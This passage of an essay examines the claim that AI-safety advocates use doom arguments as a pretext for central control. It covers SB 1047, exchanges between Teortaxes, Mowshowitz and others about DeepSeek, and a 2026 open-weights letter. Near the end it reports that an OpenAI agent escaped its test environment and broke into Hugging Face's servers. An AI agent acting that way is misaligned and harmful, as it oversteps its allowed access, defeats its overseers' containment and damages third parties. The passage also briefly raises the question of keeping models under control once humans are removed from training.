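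This is evidence against the motive claim, but it doesn't refute it. Sponsors who want a bill to pass accept amendments whatever their motives, and a patient group might take a weak law in the hope of strengthening it later. Pirate Wires argued that the bill's structure had stayed the same through many revisions: officials would write guidelines, and developers would be liable for other people's crimes. The final version did keep the duty to prevent harm by third parties, but softened it to reasonable care.

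The bill's supporters had mixed reasons for backing it. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* says that the actors' union SAG-AFTRA wrote to the governor as if it would back almost any measure against AI, because its members feared for their voices and jobs. A later open letter from people in the industry focused more on extinction. The same essay gives Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, much of the credit for Musk's endorsement. Musk owned xAI, which the bill would probably have covered. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, which counts against the charge that it was a scheme to hand AI to a few large companies.

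It is also hard to assign one motive to everyone who worries about AI risk. They include academics such as Yoshua Bengio as well as the Bay Area groups, which disagree with one another about strategy. A reader of *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* wrote that most people who talk about buying time want it for technical work on making AI safe. The reader also admitted doubting that even a hundred years of such work would be enough, which someone using the work as a pretext would be unlikely to volunteer.

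Some advocates say openly that they want fewer powerful open models. Mowshowitz titles one of his sections "Open Weights Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This". Critics who value open weights can fairly hold this against him, but he is not using talk of doom to hide his goal.

### What Teortaxes and the advocates said to each other

Teortaxes has few real exchanges on record with people who argue for AI regulation. Some people in effective altruism regard Teortaxes as sceptical of AI safety work or even hostile to it. Mowshowitz often quotes Teortaxes, usually with respect, but he mostly comments for his own readers, and Teortaxes does not answer.

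The closest thing to a debate about safety took place in January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1. Teortaxes predicted that the next big advance would be multi-agent training, in which one copy of a model sets tasks and pushes another copy to solve them, making human feedback unnecessary. The blogger Zack Davis asked what removing humans from the training loop would mean for safety, and whether there was any plan for keeping such a model under control. Davis added that one need not be "an ideological doomer to worry".

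Teortaxes answered that training should reward both copies for being "very nice", after which it would be "mostly smooth sailing", but added that this "might be harder than I put it."

Mowshowitz, who was not part of the exchange, wrote afterwards in his newsletter, in *On DeepSeek's r1*, that he had laughed at that, and he agreed that it would be harder. He doubted that getting both copies to be nice would be enough, though he thought training two copies together was worth trying. Teortaxes had conceded that a technical problem might be difficult. Neither Davis nor Teortaxes mentioned regulation, and Davis's question did not assume that the state should have any role.

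The same newsletter quotes Teortaxes as saying the Chinese Communist Party was blind to what DeepSeek had achieved and would remain so. Mowshowitz likewise thought the party was "asleep at the wheel". Neither saw DeepSeek's open release as a plan by the Chinese state.

They disagreed more sharply a few days later. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, had said on television that DeepSeek owned about 50,000 of Nvidia's restricted H100 chips, and the policy analyst Samuel Hammond also said that DeepSeek had trained on H100s. Hammond concluded that Washington should spend more on enforcing its export controls. Teortaxes called the 50,000-chip story a conspiracy theory and predicted that technically literate people would come to see those who spread it as "frauds". Teortaxes also joked that "Whale Will Never Lie To Us", a reference to DeepSeek's whale logo.

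In *DeepSeek Panic at the App Store*, Mowshowitz called this "uncharacteristically naive". Any AI company might lie, he wrote, and people who make false claims about AI rarely face consequences. But he agreed with Teortaxes on the facts and still believed DeepSeek's account of the training run, though he put the company's full costs far higher. Mowshowitz was commenting on a quotation, and Teortaxes conceded nothing because nobody had raised the objection with Teortaxes directly.

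The December 2024 argument over AidanBench was a proper exchange, but a technical one. Aidan McLaughlin, who ran the test, reported that DeepSeek-V3 ranked 22nd and agreed with a questioner that the model tended to repeat itself. Teortaxes blamed the test, but asked for separate coherence and novelty scores and promised to drop that explanation if both were low. Janus, a pseudonymous researcher who studies how models behave, said V3 followed instructions poorly when it had to reason about other minds or monitor its own output. Teortaxes agreed, but still suspected that V3 was in some respects as sharp as Anthropic's Sonnet. Mowshowitz, who reprinted the discussion, thought the test had found a real weakness.

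In these exchanges, Teortaxes readily concedes technical points but never puts the centralisation charge to anyone who could answer it, so the exchanges don't test that charge.

### The open-weights letter of 2026

Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon, Intel and Meta were among more than a hundred signatories of a July 2026 open letter supporting open-weight AI. OpenAI and Google also signed, but Anthropic did not. No dated Teortaxes post about the letter is on record, so the account's view of it is unknown, but the dispute was a new test of the charge that doom arguments serve central control.

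Mowshowitz reads the letter as a response to a possible White House ban on Chinese open models, which parts of the administration regarded as a security threat. He says some of the letter's supporters instead blamed "doomers" around Anthropic who had supposedly somehow taken control of the White House. Teortaxes said it had expected something similar in 2023, but by February 2026 it had already concluded that the opposite had happened.

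The analyst Anton Leicht called the letter "pushback against an agenda that mostly doesn't exist". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that banning Chinese models in America would not address the risks that worried it most. Anthropic wanted export controls on chips, action against companies that do industrial-scale copying of American models by training on their outputs, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

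Alexander was less satisfied with this answer. He wrote in Astral Codex Ten that Anthropic's support for open models without dangerous capabilities was ambiguous, because the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. A mandatory test that such a model could not pass would keep it off the internet, just as a ban would.

Alexander also reported that most AI safety organisations had stayed quietly neutral, and he knew of none that focused on opposing open weights. A few had proposed policies that would end open weights, but they treated this as collateral damage. He was neutral himself, partly because a fight over open weights would use up the movement's political capital. He expected the government to ban them anyway after the first serious attack, and advised safety advocates to state that prediction honestly and take no action. He also granted that defenders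 of open weights "have a point", since without open weights there are fewer ways to keep AI in ordinary people's hands, and those ways are harder.

The summer of 2026 was an excellent time for these groups to ask for central control, if they wanted it for its own sake. The White House was considering restrictions, and an OpenAI agent had just escaped its test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Ball, one of SB 1047's best-known critics, wrote that many of the risks the bill addressed were now "manifestly happening in the real world". Most safety groups still did not call for a ban. Alexander's talk of political capital shows that some of this restraint was tactical, but the restraint fits poorly with the theory that doom arguments are a pretext.

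The claim about effects held up better in the episode. Mowshowitz concedes that no bill can deal with catastrophic risk and also let anyone publish any open model regardless of what the government decides. If open models become dangerous and nobody reacts in time, he expects that either humans will lose control, or those who keep it will impose some degree of mass surveillance and, in the worst case, an authoritarian state. He argues that withholding the weights in the first place would leave people freer, but someone would still have to decide which weights to withhold.
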